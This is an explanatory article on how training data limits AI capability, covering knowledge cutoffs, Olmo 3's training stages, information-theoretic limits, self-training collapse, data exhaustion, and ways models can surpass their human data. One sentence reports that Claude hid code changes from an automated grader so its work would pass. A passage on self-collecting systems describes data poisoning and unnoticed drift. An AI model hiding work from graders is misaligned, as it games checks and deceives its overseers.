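# Training data as a limit on AI capability, and the risks of AI systems that gather their own data

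## How an AI system learns from data, and who chooses the data

Training data are the examples a machine-learning system uses to adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start with random parameters, and nearly everything they can later do comes from the text and other examples their developers give them. This leads to the common claim that a model knows only what its training data contained. Anthropic says this in almost the same words in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial for Claude users, and adds that a model's knowledge tends to be "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

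In its strong form, the claim implies a data ceiling, an upper limit that training data places on what a model can know or do. One proposed way past such a limit is to let AI systems select, generate or collect their own data. People disagree about whether the ceiling exists and whether this approach is safe. To follow either disagreement, readers need to know how training works and that the word "knows" has several meanings.

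### Cutoff dates and rare facts

For plain facts, a model is mostly limited to what its training data contains. Developers stop collecting data some time before they release a model, and the model has no record of anything later unless someone gives it a search tool. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data that ends in June, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*. For an older model, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists training data up to August 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to May. The gap probably exists because people go on writing about an event for months or years, so a dataset includes only the first few reports of events just before its cutoff.

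A single cutoff date also hides differences in how current a model's knowledge is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version, which is how improbable the text is according to the model. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff, since the model has absorbed that month's version best. Models trained on an open dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, exactly the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff in 2019, although their data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The researchers searched the training data and found two causes. Fresh crawls of the web carry a lot of old text, and the tools that remove duplicates miss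 near-copies, so stale versions of a page can outnumber the current one. This search depended on open datasets, a point that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the data for its own Olmo models, makes in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates at which their accuracy dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with a declared cutoff of July 2024, the drop came in September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and its average scores before, between and after the drops were 1.25, 0.93 and 0.05 out of 2. The researchers tentatively attributed the two drops to successive phases of training on different data. Outdated knowledge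 matters most where advice changes, as in medicine. In the test reported in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave the up-to-date answer to 70.69% of questions and an outdated one to 15.05%.

A related weakness is that a model may not learn a fact that appears only rarely in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. It reports that the relationship is causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better, but the paper estimated that the models of the day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model look up documents made its accuracy less dependent on the count. Models have grown a great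 deal since, yet *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still treats the problem as open and argues that the usual tests obscure it.

### The stages of training

Most large developers keep their training data private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released theirs, with the proportions of each source, so their Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, are a convenient example.

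Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the dataset, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly all from text that people had written for some other purpose. Web pages made up 76% of the tokens, academic documents 14%, program code 7%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The web pages run to December 2024 but the Wikipedia copy only to March 2023, so even this fully documented model has no single cutoff date.

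The Olmo team continued training on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code, question-answering and worked reasoning, and then on a set of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions on the web.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it answers requests. The data include sample requests paired with good responses. People can write these, but the Olmo team drew on a variety of leading language models, open and closed, according to the newsletter article Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Fine-tuning can also use comparisons, in which the better of two responses to the same request is marked. In the classic setup, human raters choose the better response.

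In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem without being given the answer, its attempts are scored, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from human raters or from a verifier, which is anything outside the model that checks an answer, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, or a physical experiment. The scored attempts are the training data, so the model writes the text it learns from, while people provide the problems and the scoring method. When a model operates a computer or a robot, the data are records of its actions and their results, such as a command, the error message it produced, and the next command.

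A verifier can detect only the problems it tests for. In reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that the work would pass.

Most of Olmo 3's training time still went to predicting existing text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and its two follow-on stages took about 47 days, and everything after that took about 9 days. For the next version, Olmo 3.1, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, though on about a fifth as many processors as the main run had used.

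### Facts, skill and discovery

Training data could limit which facts a model learns, how skilled it becomes and what it can discover, and these would be three different limits. Suppose a developer pretrains a model only on the move records of a million chess games between amateur club players, each record ending with the result.

Two of those players played a game in a café last week, and nobody recorded it. The model can estimate who won from their earlier results, but even a larger model could not establish the result without new data, for instance from someone who asks the players. All the evidence about cutoffs and rare facts concerns this kind of missing information.

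Playing strength is different, because no game record contains it directly. A model that imitated the amateurs perfectly would blunder as they do. But to predict the result of a game from its first twenty moves, it helps to judge the position better than either player did at the time. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, an online forum discussion, makes the general point with the results sections of scientific papers. To predict those well, a model would have to capture whatever the experiment was about, and if people could already do that, they would not have needed the experiment. The discussion also includes the objection that a system that improves through human feedback may end up stronger than any human, but the intelligence of the feedback process limits how far it can go.

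Random chess moves will produce a sequence that nobody has ever recorded within a dozen turns, but it is hard to tell the one good new opening from the thousands of bad ones. Chess makes this easier because the rules settle who has won and a computer can play out a candidate opening many times overnight, whereas a new drug needs a clinical trial. How far a model can get beyond recorded knowledge may therefore depend at least as much on how easily new ideas can be checked as on what the training data held.

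### Four degrees of control

Developers can also vary how much control they keep over what goes into the data. At one end, people choose it themselves, as when someone picks the archive of amateur games. For a modern language model, people choose the sources and write the filtering rules, but there are too many documents for anyone to read them all. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with rules about length, spam, repetition and language, and removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained.

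In the next kind of case, a model filters or rewrites the data people chose. For the chess model, a program might throw out games with gross blunders. The Olmo team trained a classifier to score every web page for quality, sorted the pages by topic and score, and repeated the best ones. In one schedule the team gives as an example, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. To set the proportions of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to their test scores, and chose the mixture with the best predicted result, which leaned heavily towards science and software. Other models did the rewriting. Alibaba's Qwen3 reworked web pages about mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned threads from the discussion site Reddit into multiple-choice questions. People still set the goal in each case, but a model determined how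 a given page was scored or rewritten.

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, rather than data recorded from people or the world. The Olmo team had a model write 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of 7,500 problems in a standard competition mathematics set. A short trial run on equal parts of this material and web text raised the score on the matching test by 13.2 points. Sources that the team labels synthetic account for about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second stage. These include mathematics pages that people wrote and Qwen3 rewrote, so the line between rewriting and generating is not sharp. Commercial developers also use synthetic data. Anthropic lists material from other models among the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, without giving its share. In self-training, the model that produces or selects the data is the one being trained or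 an earlier version of it. The chess model, for example, would play against itself and learn from its own games.

At the far end, a system acts in the world and learns from what happens. The chess model would join an online server, look for opponents, try openings on them and train on the results. People can still be in control when a system learns this way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they pick the tasks and the scoring, and the system supplies only the attempts. Self-directed data collection begins when the system decides which data to seek, make or keep, for its own training or its successor's. The chess model would be doing this if it chose which opponents to look for and which games to learn from.

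### How the disputes connect

If the stock of human records limits what a model can do, developers who want a better model have to find data elsewhere. They therefore have a reason to move along this scale, because a system that makes or gathers its own data does not have to wait for people to write more.

But switching from club archives to games from a chess server changes who can influence the data. Club archives change slowly and someone maintains them, whereas any stranger on the server can feed the model games, and a few might agree to lose on purpose to a bad opening. Deliberately planting data like this is called data poisoning. People also see a smaller share of the data. If the model selects millions of games and trains on them overnight, its play may change gradually over many rounds, which is called drift, and people may not notice until the change is large.

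People in the field hold four views about training data. The first is that a model cannot know or do more than its data contains. (A weaker worry is that the data will run out. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, lists this as one way progress could stall within a year or two, but also thinks continued rapid growth is possible.) The second is that a model can surpass the people it learned from, because predicting their writing well can require knowing more than they did. The third is that AI systems should gather their own data by learning from experience, because the world is an unlimited source of data, unlike human records. The fourth is that systems that do this become unsafe, because outsiders can corrupt what they learn and the systems' own choices can move their behaviour away from what their developers intended. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example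 that learning from experience works and that it is dangerous.

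## The view that a model cannot know more than its data contains

People who believe in a data ceiling think an AI model cannot know more than its training data contains, just as someone who has learned about a country from a single guidebook cannot report what the guidebook leaves out, however often they reread it. A theorem from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another, formalizes this intuition. The theorem is correct, but it constrains AI systems less than people often think.

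### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a prize is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely, a person can always find it with three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. Each bit of information halves the number of boxes left. The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information between the world X and some data D is usually written I(X;D).

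Suppose the world affects a model M only through the data. The data processing inequality is then

I(X;M) ≤ I(X;D)

which means that the model cannot hold more information about the world than the data did. To see why, imagine a person who has the data. They could train the model themselves, so having only the model cannot put them in a better position to guess something about the world.

Suppose the data shows only that the prize is in the left half of the row. That is 1 bit, which leaves four boxes and 2 bits of uncertainty, so the best guess will be right 1 time in 4. A developer could use a model with a trillion parameters, train on the sentence a million times, or train on a thousand essays the model wrote about the sentence, and the best guess would still be right 1 time in 4. To do better, someone has to open a box or ask a person who knows.

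The inequality holds only if D includes every source of the model's information about the world. For a modern language model, these sources are the pretraining text, the judgements of human raters, the results of any programs the model runs, and whatever its designers knew when they built it. So the argument does not show that a model is limited to what is in its pretraining text.

The ceiling also depends on the data as a whole. Suppose the boxes are numbered 1 to 8 from the left, and a second document, by a different author, reveals only that the prize is in an even-numbered box. A model that combines the two documents can narrow the prize to box 2 or box 4 and guess right half the time, while each author could guess right only a quarter of the time. A model can therefore know more than any of the people who wrote its data without violating the inequality.

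### Models that train on their own output

The argument has the most force against self-training, because there the new data comes from the model itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out the reasoning for a model that generates its own questions and answers and retrains on them over many rounds. Let X be the thing the model is trying to learn and P its parameters at the start of a round. The model generates data using P and some random noise, then trains on that data to reach new parameters P′. Nothing in the process depends on X except through P, so the data processing inequality gives

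I(X;P′) ≤ I(X;P).

The same holds in every later round, so each version of the model has at most the information the previous version had. A model whose only information is that the prize is in the left half can generate a million guesses, but those guesses are not evidence about where the prize is.

This result, which Wang and colleagues call Generative Containment, holds for any method of generating data and any method of training, as long as no outside signal enters. Either step can use any amount of randomness, provided it is independent of X. But if someone adds a document from elsewhere, or checks the model's answers against a correct answer key, the loop is open and information can increase.

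The inequality does not imply that a model will get worse if it learns from itself, since a model that did not change would satisfy it. Models often do get worse, though, as predicted in many descriptions of self-training. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, for 15 rounds on mathematics questions it had generated. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and had fallen to 28.93% by round 15.

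The training procedure in that run compared answers with the true ones, so the run was not a closed loop. The model still declined, so a lack of outside information cannot fully explain the decline. The researchers think the model kept practising solutions it could already produce until it lost the others. When they drew eight solutions to each test problem, the average number of different correct solutions fell from 2.64 in round 4 to 1.41 in round 15.

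The same researchers propose a way to detect when a loop has stopped producing anything new. They fit a very small language model to one round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. They call this difference the learnable information gain. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, the gain equals the change in how varied the data is plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In five other self-training methods, it also fell to a low level before the peak.

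This makes it a useful signal for when to stop, but it measures novelty, not truth. A round of fresh nonsense would also score highly, because it would be hard for the small model to predict. The score is also different from the mutual information in the inequality, which nobody can measure directly for a real model and a subject as broad as mathematics.

### How much outside data a loop needs

No developer plans to cut a model off from the world completely. More realistically, a system would take in some outside data while producing more and more of its own. Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that such a system also fails, and concludes that the technological singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence through self-improvement, is not near.

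In Zenil's model, a share α of each generation's training data is authentic, and the rest comes from the previous generation. The original version of the paper, from January 2026, claims that the system inevitably degenerates as α shrinks towards zero. Its output becomes less varied, and its representation of the truth drifts, because it has less and less outside data to correct it.

Successive models lose variety because a finite training sample can miss rare words. Suppose a model produces a certain word once in every 10,000 words, and its successor trains on a sample of 5,000. The sample will probably not include the word, and a successor that copies the sample faithfully will never produce it. No later generation can recover the word from its predecessor's output. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two random draws from a model's output differ. In the simplest case, where each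 generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items, this chance falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average.

A later revision of the paper is more careful, and its mathematics weakens the claim that collapse is inevitable. The share of authentic data can shrink toward zero without harm as long as its cumulative effect is large enough. The model's original error eventually disappears if the shares in successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains forever if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. This assumes that each generation learns its mixture perfectly. With finite samples, the sample size also has to grow fast enough to keep random errors small compared with the correction from authentic data.

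Zenil also argues in the revision that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy of it, so imitation gives it no direction in which to improve. Zenil considers this more important for self-improvement than a general proof of collapse would be. Something other than imitation has to determine which changes count as improvements. Zenil accepts that a verifier or the rules of a game can do this, even if the model wrote nearly all of its own training text.

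The remaining objection to a singularity is that a self-improving system may have no reliable way to check its work. The rules of chess can stay the same as a chess program improves, but a system that improves at everything would also need better tests of its own work. If it writes those tests itself, it may accept wrong answers because they agree with its other answers. This is a reasonable worry about open-ended self-improvement, but it doesn't prove that self-improvement must fail.

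### What a sentence leaves out

A related argument is that text leaves out much of what people mean by it. In a 2020 thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and reads the messages two people send each other. They argued that the octopus could never learn what the messages mean, because it has never seen the world the messages describe.

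Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn this kind of doubt into a theorem. A speaker has a meaning in mind and produces an utterance in some context, and a listener who sees only the utterance tries to recover the meaning. The more uncertain the meaning remains once the listener has the utterance, the lower the limit on how often any listener can be right. If p is the chance of being right, the limit is

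p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1).

Here H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after the utterance, |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Because p appears on both sides, the researchers solve for it numerically. The remaining uncertainty includes both ambiguity that nothing can resolve and ambiguity that the context would resolve if the listener had it. More training text reduces neither, so the limit applies even to a perfect learner with unlimited data.

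The researchers first tested the theorem on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had one fixed meaning. The other five, a little like the word "here", gave no information about the meaning on their own but determined it exactly when combined with the context. By changing how often each kind of symbol appeared, they made six languages, ranging from one where the symbol alone gave no information about the meaning to one where it gave complete information. Small neural networks that saw only the symbols stayed under the predicted limit in all six languages, and did better as the symbols became more informative.

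The test on real language used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can work it out, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns was intended, using only the subtitle. The pronoun was missing from about 20% of the subtitles. The theorem gave a limit of 0.94. A simple baseline that repeated the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" when it wasn't scored 0.85, and none of the six language models did much better.

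The formula can set the limit far too high, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may not mean that a better model is possible. In the box example, with eight boxes and 2 bits of uncertainty left, it gives a limit of about 63%, but the best possible success rate is 25%. The paper also counts only thirteen forms for an utterance in this task, the twelve pronouns and a gap. The limit therefore seems to leave out clues in the rest of the sentence. If so, a good enough model could exceed it. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Cheng and Cotterell think stronger ones might get closer to the limit.

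A second test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. The models had to recover the colour, to within a set tolerance, from a description such as "darkish red". At the tolerance the researchers highlight, every model scored below the limit of 0.70. The researchers had kept only the rounds in which the human players succeeded, but those players could see the three colours and the models could not.

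The theorem is about a single utterance without its context, including the earlier conversation. A language model usually reads much more than one sentence. If the previous line of a script names the person being addressed, a model that reads both lines has the missing information. The same mathematics would give a limit for the whole script, but probably a much higher one. So the result supports the octopus argument for information that is never written down, such as what two characters are looking at, but it does not show that text in general is a poor source of meaning.

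### How much text there is

Even if text contained everything worth knowing, developers could run short of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, forecasts when this might happen. It estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the paper's rule of thumb, a token is about 0.8 English words. Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 2% of the central estimate.

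The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for developers using the same text more than once. In 2022 the group had estimated about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that half of it would be curated material such as books and papers. Over the next two years, the estimate rose about fivefold because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections. It rose by another factor of two to five because others found that models can train on the same text several times without much loss.

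A model does not absorb everything in a document the first time, so this second adjustment, repeating documents, can bring it closer to the limit that the data processing inequality sets. It does not raise that limit, because repetition adds no information to the data.

To forecast when models would use the whole stock, the researchers combined two projections. For one, they extended the past growth of training datasets. For the other, they calculated how much data would make the best use of the expected growth in computing power, assuming around 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated an 80% chance that developers would reach full use of the stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, the group had forecast 2024 for high-quality text.

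The date also depends on what developers want from a model. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run, so companies with many users have a reason to use more data than the 20-token rule suggests. If they use 5 times as much, the text is forecast to run out by 2027. At 100 times as much, which the researchers thought could be profitable in some circumstances, it would have run out by 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a leading open model at the time, used 10 times as much.

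Using all the text would not stop progress immediately. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. Their forecast also leaves out private messages, images, video and synthetic data. In 2024 they regarded synthetic data as reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, but they expected heavy investment in new kinds of data, or in learning more from the same data, to succeed. They forecast when one source of data would stop growing fast enough, and did not predict a lasting limit on capability.

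### Facts and skill

The data processing inequality shows that a closed loop cannot discover new facts about the world. This limit need not apply to a model's skill, because data can contain information that a learner with limited time cannot extract.

Zenil concedes this in the revised paper and illustrates it with a list of digits. Adapted to the boxes, the data would be seven zeros and a single one, which marks the box with the prize. The list contains all 3 bits. A learner with time to read only the first four digits finds the prize half the time and is otherwise left with four boxes, so it gains 2 bits on average. With more time it gains the third bit, although the data has not changed. (Epiplexity, a measure that other researchers proposed in 2026, is meant to capture how much a learner with limited computing power can get out of its data.)

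Mathematics is an extreme case. A large number determines its prime factors, so a learner that has the number has all the information it needs to find them, but finding them may take years of computation. Wang and colleagues let X stand for a "target capability", but their result limits that capability only as far as it depends on facts the model does not have. More computation can still improve a skill that consists of working things out.

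Their own experiments are a good example. In the training method they recommend, the model answers each of its questions eight times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Apart from the settings the researchers chose, the model gets no outside information about which answers are right. Training stops when the learnable information gain stays low. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.58 to 53.55, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.27 to 58.94.

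Voting can do this because it makes better use of the information a model already has. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time, and training on the majority answer can teach the model to do as well in a single attempt. On a question the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and the same training will make the model worse. Voting cannot find the prize, because a model that has learned only that the prize is in the left half will spread its guesses evenly over four boxes, and the box with the most votes will still contain the prize only 1 time in 4.

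## The view that a model can surpass the people whose data it learned from

A model that improves by voting on its own answers may still be worse than the people who wrote its training data. Some researchers think a model can become better than those people at the things they wrote about, even if it learned only to predict their writing. They give three main reasons: predicting a text can be harder than writing it, different people's mistakes can cancel out, and computation can reveal patterns in the data that nobody has noticed.

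### Predicting and imitating

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the rest. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still produce the list in moments, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the factors from the products.

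*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) uses a list like this to argue that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) The same is true of much ordinary writing. Authors spend days on a page that a model has to predict token by token, with limited computation for each one. News reports describe events that nobody foresaw. Training keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model has passed human ability.

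A model also has to predict people's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows the person she is playing so well that she can guess which errors they will make. She makes those errors on stage, but she is not as error-prone as that person. A model could therefore be superhuman at predicting people and still write just like them, mistakes included, so its ordinary output may not reveal what it can do.

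*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more concrete example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. He never found the law behind its movement, but Johannes Kepler used his records to work out that planets move in ellipses, which helped Newton develop his theory of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts from before the end of 1601 that has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Its predictions would improve if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, so training would strengthen any part of the model that helped with this, even though Brahe himself could not do it.

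The example is about what training rewards, which is a separate question from whether present training methods actually produce such a model. Yudkowsky and Soares also separate the two questions on the If Anyone Builds It page. In early 2025 they thought language models had not quite reached that point, and they later added a note that AI systems had begun to do new mathematics.

Critics in the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to its conclusion that the task GPTs learn is "harder than being an actual human", because this compares a task with a level of ability. A fair comparison needs a standard of performance for each task, such as predicting what one's eyes will see well enough to live a normal life, or predicting the internet almost perfectly. The critics also pointed out that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system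 will reach, which depends on its design and computing power. They did not dispute that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, because the force follows from the masses and distances. This model's forces were badly wrong, and the formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law and changed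 with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

Accurate predictions do not require the right law. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the backward movement of Mars using circles that turned on other circles, and with enough circles this method can fit almost any path.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model therefore represented neighbouring positions as no more closely related than positions at opposite ends of the solar system, and its internal map of space was still distorted after 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues gave their own model numerical coordinates instead. They also added noise to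 its training inputs so that it would learn to cope with small errors rather than let them build up over a long prediction. Given a long history of positions, this model learned to fit an ellipse through all of them and continue the curve, as Kepler had done. When the researchers limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

Orbital data of this kind therefore contain enough to learn Newton's law, and the first model failed for other reasons. But Liu's team already knew the law they wanted the model to learn. Showing the model only recent positions builds in the assumption that a planet's next position depends only on its current state, which is a substantial piece of physics. Nobody in 1601 could have known to do this, although someone could have tried several lengths of position history and seen which model did best on new problems.

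A test closer to the original example would use historical text, and suitable models now exist. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts. If a model like this worked out a law that scientists discovered only after its training text was published, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's argument.

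### Pooling what many people know

A predictor that has learned people's mistakes will normally repeat them, but choosing the most popular answer can remove some of them. In *Transcendence*, a blog post about their research, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a man who has never played chess facing a decent opponent in an auditorium full of weak players. Before each of his moves, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and he plays the most popular one. Each audience member would blunder once or twice in a game. If they blunder at different moments, the majority will avoid most blunders, and the novice will play better than any of them could alone.

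A model trained on the moves of many players can take the same kind of vote. In each position, it gives every move a probability, which is roughly the share of players who would choose it. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how the model picks a move from these probabilities. Usually the chance of picking a move is proportional to

p^(1/T)

where p is the move's original probability. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As T falls towards zero, the model picks the most likely move almost every time.

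Suppose two players each find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one wrongly moves a knight and the other a rook. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.3. At T = 1, it is right 40% of the time, like the players. At T = 0.25, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 4, so the weights are 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the best move and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for each mistake. Dividing by the total, 0.0418, gives the best move a probability of about 0.61. The model now does better than both players, although each of them made their mistake more often than they found the best move.

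In the paper behind the blog post, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a lower temperature is necessary if all the players contribute equally in every position. At T = 1, the model's average score is the average of the k players' scores,

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

and an average cannot be higher than its highest member. A low enough temperature lets the model surpass every player if always choosing its most likely move would beat the best of them. The data need not even come from several people. A single player who slips at random would also do, because the slips are spread over many moves while the good choices agree.

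The researchers tested this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. (The average player is rated around 1500.) The training text contained only moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 only reached about the level of the best of those players.

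Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering T from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. After about 15 moves, most games reach a position that appears in no other game, so the model has to predict what players would do from similar positions rather than count the moves they made in that exact one.

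Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because those players' moves are too similar. On their account, random mistakes explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but not the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The stronger players probably share gaps in their understanding, which a vote among them cannot fill. The researchers measured how widely moves varied in positions that came up often, and found less variety as the rating limit rose. Three datasets are not much evidence, though, and most of the recurring positions are from early or late in the game. All three models also ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing a board. Maia 1, an earlier chess model with a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at around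 1500, which fits the researchers' explanation somewhat better.

Like training on majority answers, lowering the temperature does harm when the most common choice is a mistake. If both players in the example had made the same mistake 60% of the time, the best move would have a probability of 0.4 at T = 1 but only about 0.16 at T = 0.25. At a temperature near zero, the model would make the mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors by lowering the temperature is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

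A model can still avoid a common mistake if people who know the subject better write more about it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly but only 10% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each would score 50% on an even mix. If the doctor wrote 90% of the medical answers in the training data and the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal ones, a model that imitates the data would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even at T = 1. The proof about temperature does not apply here because the doctor and the lawyer do not contribute equally to every answer.

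Abreu and colleagues tested the pooling of knowledge in an invented world of people, places and jobs. Simulated experts who each knew some of the facts wrote paragraphs about this world, and a small language model learned from the paragraphs. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy came close to 100%.

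The model was much worse at combining facts when no single expert knew them all. For example, one expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, and the question would be where the film's director was born. A 1-billion-parameter model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, in this case the director's name. The researchers left out what they call skill discovery.

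### Learning more with more computation

Writing out the intermediate step let the model do more computation with the facts it already had, without giving it any new ones. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues designed epiplexity, the measure mentioned earlier, to capture gains of this kind (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a program that predicts the data, followed by the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. A longer program may need fewer corrections. Among all the programs that run within a given time limit, the best is the program P that makes the total

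|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average length of the corrections for data X. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program, and it stands for the structure a learner can find within the time limit. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the learner. The sequence 010101… has little of either. Random noise has a great deal of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

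The time limit can greatly change the result. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence, for example 1,000 bits into a million. In classical information theory, the sequence contains only 1,000 bits of information, because someone with unlimited time could try every seed. But to any learner with a realistic time limit, it looks like nearly a million random bits.

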